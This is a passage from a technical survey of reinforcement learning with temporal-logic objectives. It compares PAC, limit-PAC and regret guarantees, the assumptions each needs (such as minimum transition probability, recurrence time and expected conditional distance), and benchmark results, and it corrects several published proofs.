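| philosophers-3 | 956 | 1 | 0 | 10²⁰⁶⁸ |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.867 | 0 | 10⁹⁹⁴⁷ |
| rabin-3 | 27,766 | 0.026 | 0 | 10¹¹⁰⁰⁹⁷ |

With p_min alone, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on 6 of the 16 problems and still had width 1 on 5 of them. When the number of successors was also known, it was narrower than 0.1 on all 16. In these tests, knowing the number of successors helped much more than knowing p_min, the lower bound on transition probabilities.

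The 2014 algorithm satisfies the PAC definition for a learner that knows p_min and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions. Its step counts are so large that this finite guarantee can mean little in practice. For comparison, the universe is about 10²⁶ nanoseconds old. In their 2024 paper, Brázdil and colleagues fix errors in the earlier version's proofs and also report errors in the delayed Q-learning paper that it built on.

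Yang and colleagues class the 2019 algorithm as a best-effort method and do not list it among those that rely on extra knowledge. But it takes a bound on p_min as an input, and without one its upper estimate would be of little use. Any action that has always left the robot in place might still lead to the goal with a probability too small to have shown up in the samples, so the upper estimate could never safely fall below 1.

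The lower estimate needs no such knowledge. If the crossing policy reaches the goal dry and stays there in 90 per cent of 738 trajectories, its satisfaction probability is at least 0.85 with 95 per cent confidence. This assumes that staying at the goal is safe, which is obvious to the designer but not to the learner, though plain F *goal* doesn't require that assumption. No policy's satisfaction probability can exceed 1, so this policy is at most 0.15 below optimal. A best-effort guarantee is therefore most useful for F formulas that some policy satisfies nearly always. If even the best policy often fails, the guarantee gives little information about how close a policy is to optimal.

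### Knowing how long the best policy takes

A designer may find it easier to estimate a time than a probability. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) uses a number of steps T large enough that, from any state, the best policy's probability of entering an accepting end component within T steps differs by at most ε from its probability of ever entering one.

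Their learner counts a state as known once it has accurate enough estimates for every action there. It then plans T steps ahead and treats every unknown state as a success, so the plan either does well or leads the learner to an unknown state. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy within 3ε of optimal. The number of samples is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ, and does not depend on the size of the automaton. On an example with eight states, T = 15, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, learning took 274,968 steps, although the policy was already optimal after 204,468.

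In later papers, Yang and colleagues say this result assumes knowledge of the time T, while Perez and colleagues say it assumes knowledge of the transition graph. The result needs both, as the earlier example of the robot on a perch shows. Staying is best if the perch never collapses, and jumping, which succeeds half the time, is best if the perch has some tiny probability of collapsing at each step. In both cases the best policy decides the outcome within one step, so T = 1 is correct. But no policy is within 0.2 of optimal in both cases, and a learner that has seen no collapse cannot tell them apart. The transition graph distinguishes them, because only one graph contains a transition from the perch to the ground. Fu and Topcu list T among the inputs but not the graph, although their proof compares the true environment only with models that have the same possible transitions.

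They add that if the learner doesn't know T, it can start with T = 1 and raise it step by step. It then can't tell when T is large enough, so it loses the finite guarantee.

### The ε-recurrence time

Perez and colleagues avoid needing a graph by choosing a time that covers bad policies as well as good ones. Under a fixed policy with finite memory, whether a trajectory satisfies the formula depends on the bottom strongly connected component, or trap, where it ends up. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a trajectory of length T visits every state of some such component twice. The environment's ε-recurrence time is the largest of these times over all policies that depend only on the current product state.

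On a perch that collapses with probability p at each step, the policy of staying must be included. Its recurrence time is about 2.3/p for ε = 0.1. A learner given T = 1,000 can therefore rule out collapse probabilities far below 0.0023, and it can detect any larger one with enough samples.

The definition needs a small correction, because visiting every state twice does not show that the trajectory can return to all of them. Suppose a machine starts in *work*, moves to *idle* with probability 0.05 at each step, and returns from *idle* with probability q. If q is positive, the two states form one component. However small q is, more than 90 per cent of trajectories spend at least two steps in *work* and then two in *idle* within 62 steps, so the recurrence time for ε = 0.1 is at most about 62. But G F *work* has probability 1 if q is positive and 0 if q is zero, and when q is small, 62 steps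 provide almost no evidence about whether it is zero.

The published proof wrongly infers that the states seen twice can all reach one another. The inference becomes valid if the trajectory must visit every state of the component and then visit them all again. With this change, the recurrence time of the machine grows like 1/q, as it should.

The ω-PAC algorithm takes the numbers of states |S| and actions |A| in the product, along with T, ε and δ. It computes a number k from these and proceeds as follows.

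1. Count a pair of a state and an action as known once the learner has tried it k times.
2. Build a model that uses the observed frequencies for known pairs and sends every unknown pair to an imaginary state in which the formula is satisfied.
3. Compute the best policy for this model.
4. Run the policy from the initial state for T steps and update the counts.
5. Return the policy if it can reach only known pairs within T steps in the model. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

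The imaginary state gives unknown pairs a high value in the model, so the model's optimal value is never much below the true optimal value. If the policy can reach an unknown pair, following the policy is likely to produce new information. Otherwise, the model is accurate wherever the policy goes.

For the model to be accurate enough, each transition probability has to be within ε/(|S|T) of the true value. An error of that size in up to |S| transitions per step, over T steps, adds up to at most ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, this requires

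k = ⌈ (|S|T/ε)² · ln(2|S||A|/δ) / 2 ⌉.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned policy is within 6ε of optimal. Perez and colleagues also bound the number of steps during which the current policy is more than 9ε from optimal. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it is at most

Õ( |S|³|A|T³ / ε⁴ ).

No transition probability appears in this bound. T has taken over that role, and in the lever hall it grows like 1/p.

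### Two experiments with ω-PAC

Perez and colleagues tried the algorithm on a small grid where the robot must visit two cells repeatedly without falling into a trap. A diagonal move goes in each of its two directions with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.2. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and the recurrence time is 19 for ε = 0.05.

With δ = 0.1, the formula gives k ≈ 71 million tries for each of the 48 pairs. The program took about 40 minutes, and every run that Perez and colleagues observed returned an optimal policy. The theorem guarantees much less, because 6ε is 0.3 here.

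The second environment is a chain of eight states in which the robot can either continue or try for success. The probability of success halves from one state to the next. For ε = 1/60, which makes 6ε equal to 0.1, k is about 43 million. In 20 runs at each of several settings, a much smaller k usually gave good policies. Perez and colleagues conclude that the bounds could be improved, though two environments this small cannot show by how much.

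They also give an upper bound on the recurrence time of a fixed policy for users who know p_min but not T:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For the grid, where p_min is 0.2, this comes to about 22 billion steps instead of 19. A designer who knows only p_min therefore gains little by converting it into a recurrence time.

### The average length of a successful run

For reachability, it is enough to know a simpler number, the expected conditional distance, which is the average length of a successful run. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee introduced it in 2024.

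This number restores the guarantee because it gives a deadline that most successful runs meet. Let d be the expected conditional distance of an optimal policy. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction ε of its successful runs take longer than d/ε steps, so changing F *goal* to "reach the goal within d/ε steps" lowers the policy's value by at most ε. The new formula is finitary, so a PAC algorithm can find a policy within ε of optimal for it. The policy it finds is within 2ε of optimal for F *goal*, because any run that meets the deadline also satisfies the original formula.

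On the six tiles, a successful crossing takes about 2.2 steps on average, so with ε = 0.05 a deadline of 45 steps is enough. In the lever hall with p = 0.001, the deadline is 20,000 steps.

The argument does not apply to safety formulas. A robot that has stayed on its perch until the deadline may still fall later, so a policy can do well on the bounded formula and fail the original one. To use the expected conditional distance for all of LTL, a learner must first find the states from which the robot can satisfy the formula with certainty, which requires the transition graph.

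### The assumptions side by side

Access to a generative model does not by itself restore a finite guarantee, because the lower bound from the lever hall also applies to learners with that access. A 2022 algorithm by Voloshin and colleagues, which Perez and colleagues describe as relying on a generative model, must therefore make a further assumption about the environment.

| Result | What the learner has to know | Objectives | Guarantee |
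|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Topcu, 2014 | Transition graph, and T for the best policy | LTL | Within 3ε, samples polynomial in T |
| Brázdil and colleagues, 2014 | p_min, limits on the numbers of states and actions | Reachability, with an extension to LTL | PAC, with enormous sample numbers |
| Ashok and colleagues, 2019 | p_min | Reachability, also in games | Valid interval at any time, possibly of width 1 |
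| Voloshin and colleagues, 2022 | Generative model and a further assumption | LTL | PAC |
| Perez and colleagues, 2023 | Numbers of states and actions, ε-recurrence time | LTL | Within 6ε, samples polynomial in the recurrence time |
| Svoboda and colleagues, 2024 | Expected conditional distance | Reachability | PAC |

Work from 2026 has mostly extended these results rather than replacing their assumptions. Asadi and colleagues applied the expected conditional distance to games. Palasamudram and colleagues adapted the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues to guess p_min in stages, which gives a guarantee only in the limit.

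### Where the number could come from

A usable p_min is available for some environments. Ashok and colleagues point out that a program can find it from a model written in the PRISM model checker's language without building the state space. The same p_min works for every formula, because a deterministic automaton adds no randomness to the product. A recurrence time is less convenient because it depends on the product, so a new formula can change it.

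A learner cannot determine p_min from samples, because the dangerous transitions are the ones missing from the data, and the smallest observed frequency doesn't account for them. Data can refute a proposed bound but never confirm it. For example, seeing a transition only once in a million tries would refute a p_min of 0.001.

If the proposed bound is smaller than the true p_min, the learner only wastes samples, but a bound that is too large can produce a confident error. Suppose each pull of a lever in the hall works with probability one in a million, and the designer sets p_min to 0.001. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues treats the hall as a trap if it has seen no exit after roughly 11,000 pulls of each lever, which happens with a probability of about 98 per cent. It then reports that the best probability of reaching the goal is exactly 0, with an interval of width 0, although the true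 value is 1.

An error in the expected conditional distance is less harmful. If d is too small, the learner still returns a near-optimal policy for the deadline d/ε, and the designer can judge whether that deadline was reasonable. The designer may also have a fair idea of d, for example from knowing how long a successful delivery takes. So I would choose this assumption over the others for tasks that end in reaching something.

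Limited numerical precision in a simulator provides, in principle, a lower bound on p_min. Palasamudram and colleagues consider environments whose probabilities are fractions with a common denominator D for each state and action, so every nonzero probability is at least 1/D. Python's standard random number generator returns multiples of 2⁻⁵³, so if each transition depends on one such number, p_min is at least 2⁻⁵³, or about 10⁻¹⁶. A learner that tried one action in one state a billion times per second would need about ten months to have a 0.95 probability of seeing a successor this unlikely. If a transition depends on two random numbers, the bound drops to 2⁻¹⁰⁶.

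Rounding every probability in a simulator to a multiple of 0.001 gives a practical bound of 2,995 tries. But it also turns a perch that collapses with probability 0.0001 per step into one that never collapses, which changes the best policy from jumping to staying. The guarantee then holds for the simulator, but a real robot that follows the learned policy eventually falls.

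## Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A designer without a trustworthy bound on p_min can keep the formula and weaken the guarantee. The learner must still find a near-optimal policy after finitely many samples, but nobody has to be able to tell when it has.

The robot on its perch shows how much easier it is to give a guarantee that holds only in the limit. The robot can stay, or jump and land safely with probability 0.5, and the formula is G ¬*fallen*. Suppose the learner tests the perch forever, and recommends staying until it first sees a collapse and jumping from then on. If the perch never collapses, every recommendation is optimal. If it collapses with some positive probability per step, the learner eventually sees a collapse with probability 1, and its recommendations are optimal from then on. But the learner never gets confirmation that a sound perch is sound, and it may recommend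 staying on an unsound one a billion times before it sees a collapse.

### Objectives as nested limits

No program can score F *goal*, but a program can score "reach the goal within n steps" for any n. As n grows, these scores settle on the right one for every trajectory, so F *goal* is a limit of computable objectives. Yang uses this idea in the 2025 thesis to represent uncomputable objectives in general, with several limits nested where necessary:

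f(w) = lim(n₁→∞) … lim(nₖ→∞) g(n₁, …, nₖ, w).

Here one program computes g, and we take the innermost limit, the one in nₖ, first.

By Yang's theorem, every measurable objective, meaning one for which expected scores make sense, has this form, except that the program may need to read an infinite string that no program can produce. The proof uses the standard result that every measurable function can be built from continuous functions by taking limits repeatedly. It then uses a theorem by Yasugi, Mori and Tsujii that for any continuous objective and any accuracy, some program approximates the objective to that accuracy. Writing the programs for accuracies ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on one after another gives an infinite string, which a single interpreter can read to compute the objective.

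Taking a limit sometimes makes the string unnecessary. For example, the weights of the earlier uncomputable objective depend on which programs halt. For each n, a program can compute a version of this objective that counts program i as halting only if it halts within n steps. These versions converge to the original objective as n grows.

The theorem is slightly too strong, because for some objectives no finite number of repetitions is "often enough". Suppose m is the number of steps before the first *a*, and the objective applies a test to the rest of the trajectory that needs m nested limits. No fixed k is large enough for this objective, because m can be arbitrarily large. This doesn't affect temporal logic, where two limits are always enough.

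### Limit PAC-learnability

For the learning guarantee, Yang fixes an environment and a finite set Π of deterministic policies. An objective f is limit PAC-learnable if there is a sequence of PAC-learnable objectives f₁, f₂, … such that, for every policy in Π and every ε > 0,

Pr[ |fₙ(w) − f(w)| > ε ] → 0 as n → ∞,

where w is the policy's random trajectory. In other words, the approximations converge to f in probability.

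Because scores are bounded, each policy's value under fₙ then approaches its value under f. Since Π is finite, all these values are within η of the true ones once n is large enough. From then on, a policy within ε of the best in Π for fₙ is within ε + 2η of the best in Π for f.

The learner works through n = 1, 2, 3, … and finds a near-optimal policy for each fₙ. If Π is finite, it can try every policy. The six-tile world has 15,625 deterministic policies that depend only on the current tile. For a formula with deadline n and ε = δ = 0.1, applying Okamoto's bound to all of these policies together requires 2,531 trajectories of n steps per policy, or about 40 million trajectories in total. As n grows, the trajectories get longer but the number required stays the same.

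If Π is infinite, the learner could be wrong forever. Let the formula be G ¬*water* and let fₙ require the robot to stay dry for n steps. A policy that waits n steps and then walks into the water satisfies fₙ with probability 1 and the formula with probability 0. A learner that may choose from all policies could return such a policy at every n. In a finite set, each of these policies enters the water at some fixed time, so they all fail fₙ once n is large enough.

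Yang expects the results to extend to compact sets of policies, such as those that have finite memory and pick actions at random, but this needs a further assumption. For example, a robot might wait beside the water and step in with probability q at each step. If q = 0.05/n, it stays dry for n steps with probability at least 0.95, so it is within 0.05 of optimal for fₙ. But it eventually gets wet with probability 1. The set contains such a policy for every n.

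For LTL, a finite set of policies is enough to include an optimal one. The product of the environment and the automaton always has an optimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current product state, and there are finitely many such policies.

### One limit covers formulas up to the obligation class

Yang shows that every objective f that is a single limit of computable objectives fₙ is limit PAC-learnable. To prove this, take any ε > 0 and let N(w) be the last n at which fₙ(w) and f(w) differ by more than ε, or 0 if they never do. N(w) is finite because fₙ(w) converges to f(w) on every trajectory w. So for any policy and environment, the probability that N(w) is at least n tends to 0 as n grows. Whenever fₙ(w) and f(w) differ by more than ε, N(w) is at least n, so the probability of such a difference also tends to 0.

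The same sequence f₁, f₂, … therefore converges in every environment, but how quickly it does so depends on the environment. For the two-state chain that leaves *wait* with probability q, the bounded version of F *done* comes within 0.1 of the true value at n = 22 if q is 0.1, and at about n = 2.3 million if q is one in a million.

The result covers all formulas up to and including the obligation class. Each of these is a Boolean combination of formulas F *p* and G *p*, where an automaton tracks whether *p* holds. For F *goal* ∧ G ¬*water*, let fₙ be 1 if the robot has reached the goal and not touched water within n steps, and 0 otherwise. If the robot reaches the goal at step 5 and touches water at step 80, fₙ goes from 0 to 1, then back to 0, and stays there. In general, each F part can switch from false to true only once, and each G part from true to false only once, so the value of the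 whole formula changes at most once per part.

### Why G F *a* needs a second limit

For G F *a*, no sequence of computable objectives converges on every trajectory. If one did, we could build a counterexample by repeating *a* until some fₙ scores above ⅔, then leaving out *a* until some later fₙ scores below ⅓, and alternating like this forever. Each stretch ends because an endless run of *a* would satisfy the formula, an endless run without it would violate the formula, and finitely many steps are enough to show that an fₙ has crossed its threshold. The resulting trajectory satisfies G F *a*, but its scores do not converge.

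Yang therefore uses two cutoffs. Let g(n₁, n₂, w) be 1 if each of the first n₁ steps has an *a* at or after it and before step n₂, and 0 otherwise. As n₂ goes to infinity, the condition becomes that each of the first n₁ steps has an *a* at or after it. As n₁ then goes to infinity, the condition extends to every step, which is G F *a*.

A learner needs one sequence instead of two nested ones, so both cutoffs have to grow together, with the second growing faster. If both equalled n, no steps after the last of the n steps would be checked, so g would depend only on whether *a* holds at that last step. In an environment where *a* holds at each step with probability 0.01, that version of G F *a* would have probability 0.01 instead of 1.

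Yang proves that n₁ = n and n₂ = n² work. Under a policy with finite memory, let M be the largest expected wait for the next *a* from any state, where runs on which *a* never comes count as a wait of 0. For the first n₁ steps, the expected time until every verdict is settled is at most (1 + M)n₁. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some verdict is still open at step n₂ is at most

(1 + M)n₁ / n₂ = (1 + M) / n,

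which tends to 0. M depends on the unknown transition probabilities, but the learner doesn't need it to choose the cutoffs.

The bound is loose. An *a* that follows the last of the n₁ steps also follows all the earlier ones, so g depends only on whether *a* occurs between step n₁ and step n₂. n₁ and the distance between the two cutoffs need only grow without limit, as they do for n and 2n. If *a* occurs at each step with probability 0.01, Yang's bound on the error falls below 0.05 at n = 2,020, but the actual error is below 0.05 from n = 18.

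Finite memory matters here because a policy that counts steps could make *a* true only at steps 10, 10³, 10⁹, 10²⁷ and so on. This policy satisfies G F *a*, but for infinitely many n the interval from n to n² contains no *a*, so g keeps returning to 0.

Every LTL formula can be written as a Boolean combination of formulas G F *p* and F G *p*, where an automaton tracks each *p*. It follows from Yang's argument that all of LTL is limit PAC-learnable.

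### Retracing a path, and average reward

The same method handles gridworld tasks that LTL cannot express, because the program for g can store the path.

| Task | Limits needed | Cutoffs that work |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without touching water | 1 | n |
| Reach the goal, then retrace the path back | 1 | n |
| Keep reaching the goal and retracing the path, forever | 2 | n, n² |
| At some point, begin doing this forever | 3 | n, n², n³ |

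With each new limit, the inner check has to be right on everything the next outer check reads, so its cutoff has to grow faster. The retracing program printed in the thesis starts its comparison on the goal tile, so it would reject every successful return. Starting one step later fixes this.

Long-run average reward is another uncomputable objective that needs only one limit. One of Yang's approximations is the discounted sum (1 − γ)ΣγⁱR(sᵢ), with a discount γ that changes with n. Yang's thesis gives γ = 1/(n + 1), which it describes as approaching 0, but the sum then approaches the first reward alone. The discount has to tend to 1, as in γ = n/(n + 1), and this is correct in the thesis's survey of earlier work. The discounted sums do not converge on some trajectories, for instance if rewards of 0 and 1 alternate in ever longer blocks. Under a policy with finite memory, such trajectories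 have probability 0.

Yang's strategy leaves open whether bad policies eventually stop appearing. At each n, the learner runs a PAC algorithm that may fail with probability δ. If δ is the same every time, bad policies can keep appearing forever.

### Guessing p_min in stages

Palasamudram and colleagues control these failures in an algorithm for reachability, published at ICML 2026. Their learner doesn't know p_min, so it guesses a smaller value in each stage. In stage k it uses

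p_min = ε = δ = 2⁻ᵏ.

Each stage goes as follows.

1. Simulate the environment Nₖ times. At each step, take a random action with a fixed probability μ and otherwise an action that looked best in the previous stage.
2. Add the observed transitions to a model, and merge each end component into a single state.
3. Run bounded value iteration, which computes upper and lower estimates of the best probability of reaching the target.
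4. Return a deterministic policy πₖ that depends only on the current state.

Once 2⁻ᵏ is at or below the true p_min, πₖ is within 2⁻ᵏ of optimal with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, provided Nₖ is large enough. Earlier stages have no guarantee.

There are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, so there is a positive gap between the best value and the next best. Once the error tolerance is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy of this kind must be optimal. On the six tiles, if the robot has to reach the goal before touching water, such policies can only have values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0 from the start tile. A policy gets 0.81 if it crosses correctly but never climbs back up after a slide to the ledge. The gap is 0.09, so a policy within 1/16 of optimal must be optimal. Since p_min is 0.1 here, both conditions hold from stage 4.

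Occasional failures could still go on forever. The failure probabilities 2⁻ᵏ have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. This argument doesn't work for a constant δ or for δ = 1/k, because their sums are infinite. On the six tiles, the chance of any suboptimal policy after stage 10 is at most 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + … = 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

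Only someone who knows p_min and the gap can make that calculation. In the lever hall with p at one in a million, the guess is first valid in stage 20, but the learner cannot tell from its observations that this stage differs from stage 19. Palasamudram and colleagues also say that, with probability 1, only optimal policies appear after the stage from which both conditions hold. Their proof shows something slightly weaker, because failures can still occur after that stage, though with probability 1 they stop after some finite, random stage.

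They also give a lower bound on the gap for environments with rational probabilities. If D is the largest common denominator that any action's probabilities need, the values of two policies are either equal or differ by at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|).

This follows from using Cramer's rule for systems of linear equations to write each policy's value as a ratio of two whole numbers. Two different fractions differ by at least 1 over the product of their denominators, and Cramer's rule limits how large the denominators can be. For the six tiles, with D = 10, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁸². Using this bound, a designer would have to wait until stage 272 rather than stage 4.

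### Nine benchmarks

The theoretical Nₖ is far too large to use. It must be large enough for the learner to see even the least likely transition many times, but the proof only guarantees that a single simulation will include that transition with probability (μ·2⁻ᵏ/|A|)^|S|. With μ = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the six tiles in stage 4.

In their experiments, Palasamudram and colleagues therefore let Nₖ grow only with k² and the number of states found so far. They also end a simulation when it has gone a long time without finding a new state. They ran this version ten times on each of nine standard verification problems, with a limit of 36 hours on one processor core. The table shows six of these problems.

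| Problem | States | Share of states seen | Best probability | Learned policy | Stage reached | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 272 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,467 |
| CSMA | 1,038 | 93.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569,282,328 |
| Pacman | 498 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| Philosophers | 956 | 46.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,487 |
| Rabin | 27,766 | 3.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 453,868 |
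| Zeroconf | 670 | 14.2% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 11,732 |

In the median of all nine cases, the policy's performance settled at stage 2. On Rabin, it settled after the learner had seen fewer than 4% of the states. Zeroconf does not test learning, because its best achievable probability is 0, which makes every policy optimal.

These results show that good policies can appear early, but they don't test the theorem. In stage 2 the algorithm assumes that p_min is at least ¼ and aims for an error of ¼, so the theorem would guarantee very little even with the full Nₖ. The experimenters also judged success by comparing the policies with known optimal values, whereas a user would have only the upper and lower estimates. On the Philosophers problem, these estimates began to converge around stage 16, long after the policy had become optimal.

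### Discounts that tend to 1

An earlier route to learning in the limit, from Le and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, covers all of LTL. After translating the formula into an average reward, they solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, a PAC algorithm for discounted reward runs with

discount 1 − 1/k, error 1/k and failure probability 1/k².

The failure probabilities again have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. In the other rounds, the policy is eventually optimal for average reward. If a policy's average reward is below the best by d, then as the discount tends to 1, its discounted total falls short by roughly dk, which grows with k and eventually exceeds the shrinking permitted error. As in the staged algorithm, this argument requires deterministic policies, since only then are there finitely many values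 and a smallest d.

The robot can either wait by a door that opens with probability p or gamble. Waiting has the higher discounted total only from about round 1/p on, so if p is one in a million, it takes about a million rounds for waiting to come out ahead.

The method can also require a very large reward machine. When the possible transitions are unknown, the machine has to record every transition seen so far. The product of the six tiles with a two-state automaton has up to 360 possible transitions, so the machine may have to distinguish up to 2³⁶⁰ sets of them. When the transition graph is known, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

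Le and colleagues state that, with probability 1, there is a round k₀ after which every policy is optimal for average reward, and their translation makes it optimal for the formula too. Palasamudram and colleagues mistakenly argue that this work proves only that the policies' values converge to the optimum, in contrast to their own algorithm, which returns only optimal policies from some stage on. The objection that the discount factors are unrelated to the environment's structure also fails for the waiting robot, whose policy becomes correct at about round 1/p. The 2026 paper does add an implementation and an explicit bound on the gap in terms of the environment's probabilities.

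### Counting mistakes during learning

Learning in the limit doesn't restrict how badly the learner performs in the meantime. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, make this objection to earlier work, and bound the total loss instead. Their learner follows a policy πₖ in each episode k. Its regret after K episodes is

R(K) = Σ (V_opt − V(πₖ)), summed over k = 1, …, K.

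They call an algorithm regret-free if its average regret R(K)/K tends to 0. Their algorithm is regret-free, and with probability at least 1 − δ its regret grows no faster than √K, up to logarithmic factors. To achieve this, the algorithm must be given a lower bound on p_min.

For tasks of the form ¬*bad* U *goal*, the learner starts each episode by working out which transition probabilities are compatible with its data. It picks the most favourable of these and follows the policy that would be best if they were true. The episode ends at the goal or at a deadline, and if the learner enters a bad state, it goes back to the start. If the chosen probabilities were too favourable, the learner does worse than predicted and uses the new data to correct them. Over K episodes, the deadline grows only logarithmically in K and the number of episodes that miss it grows roughly like √K, which keeps the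 total loss small.

For other formulas, the learner first uses p_min to find the transition graph, then treats accepting end components as the goal and the rest as bad. The published test for acceptance needs correcting because it examines only the largest end components. Suppose a robot can stand up or lie down at any time, and the formula is F G *up*. All its states form one large end component, which the test rejects because it includes lying down. But a robot that stays standing satisfies the formula. The test can be fixed by also looking for accepting components inside the large ones, as model checkers do.

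A user can also use a regret bound to decide when to stop, because once the bound on R(K)/K is below ε, the policies followed so far are within ε of optimal on average. This guarantee holds after finitely many episodes, but it requires knowing p_min. The constants are also large. For the six tiles with δ = 0.1, the published bound on the average would first fall below 0.1 after about 6 billion episodes, even if every deadline were only 20 steps. In a gridworld experiment, the algorithm converged in fewer episodes than Perez and colleagues' algorithm.

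Palasamudram and colleagues consider regret guarantees much weaker than their own, because they allow infinitely many bad policies. A learner could follow a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9 and every later square number. After a million episodes it would have failed in only 1,000, and its average regret would tend to 0, but the failures would never stop. The staged algorithm and Le and colleagues' method both rule this out.

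However, both allow a bad start of any length. A regret bound limits the bad start in advance, but the limit is loose. For the six tiles, with the same settings, it still allows all of the first 50 million episodes to fail.

The two kinds of guarantee also apply to different policies. Regret measures what the robot does while it is learning, whereas the staged algorithm's guarantee covers only the policy it returns. During its simulations, the algorithm keeps taking random actions with probability μ in every stage. On the six tiles, some of those actions put the robot in the water, however long it has been learning. This does no harm in a simulator, but for a physical robot Majumdar and colleagues' regret measure is the relevant one, provided someone can supply p_min.
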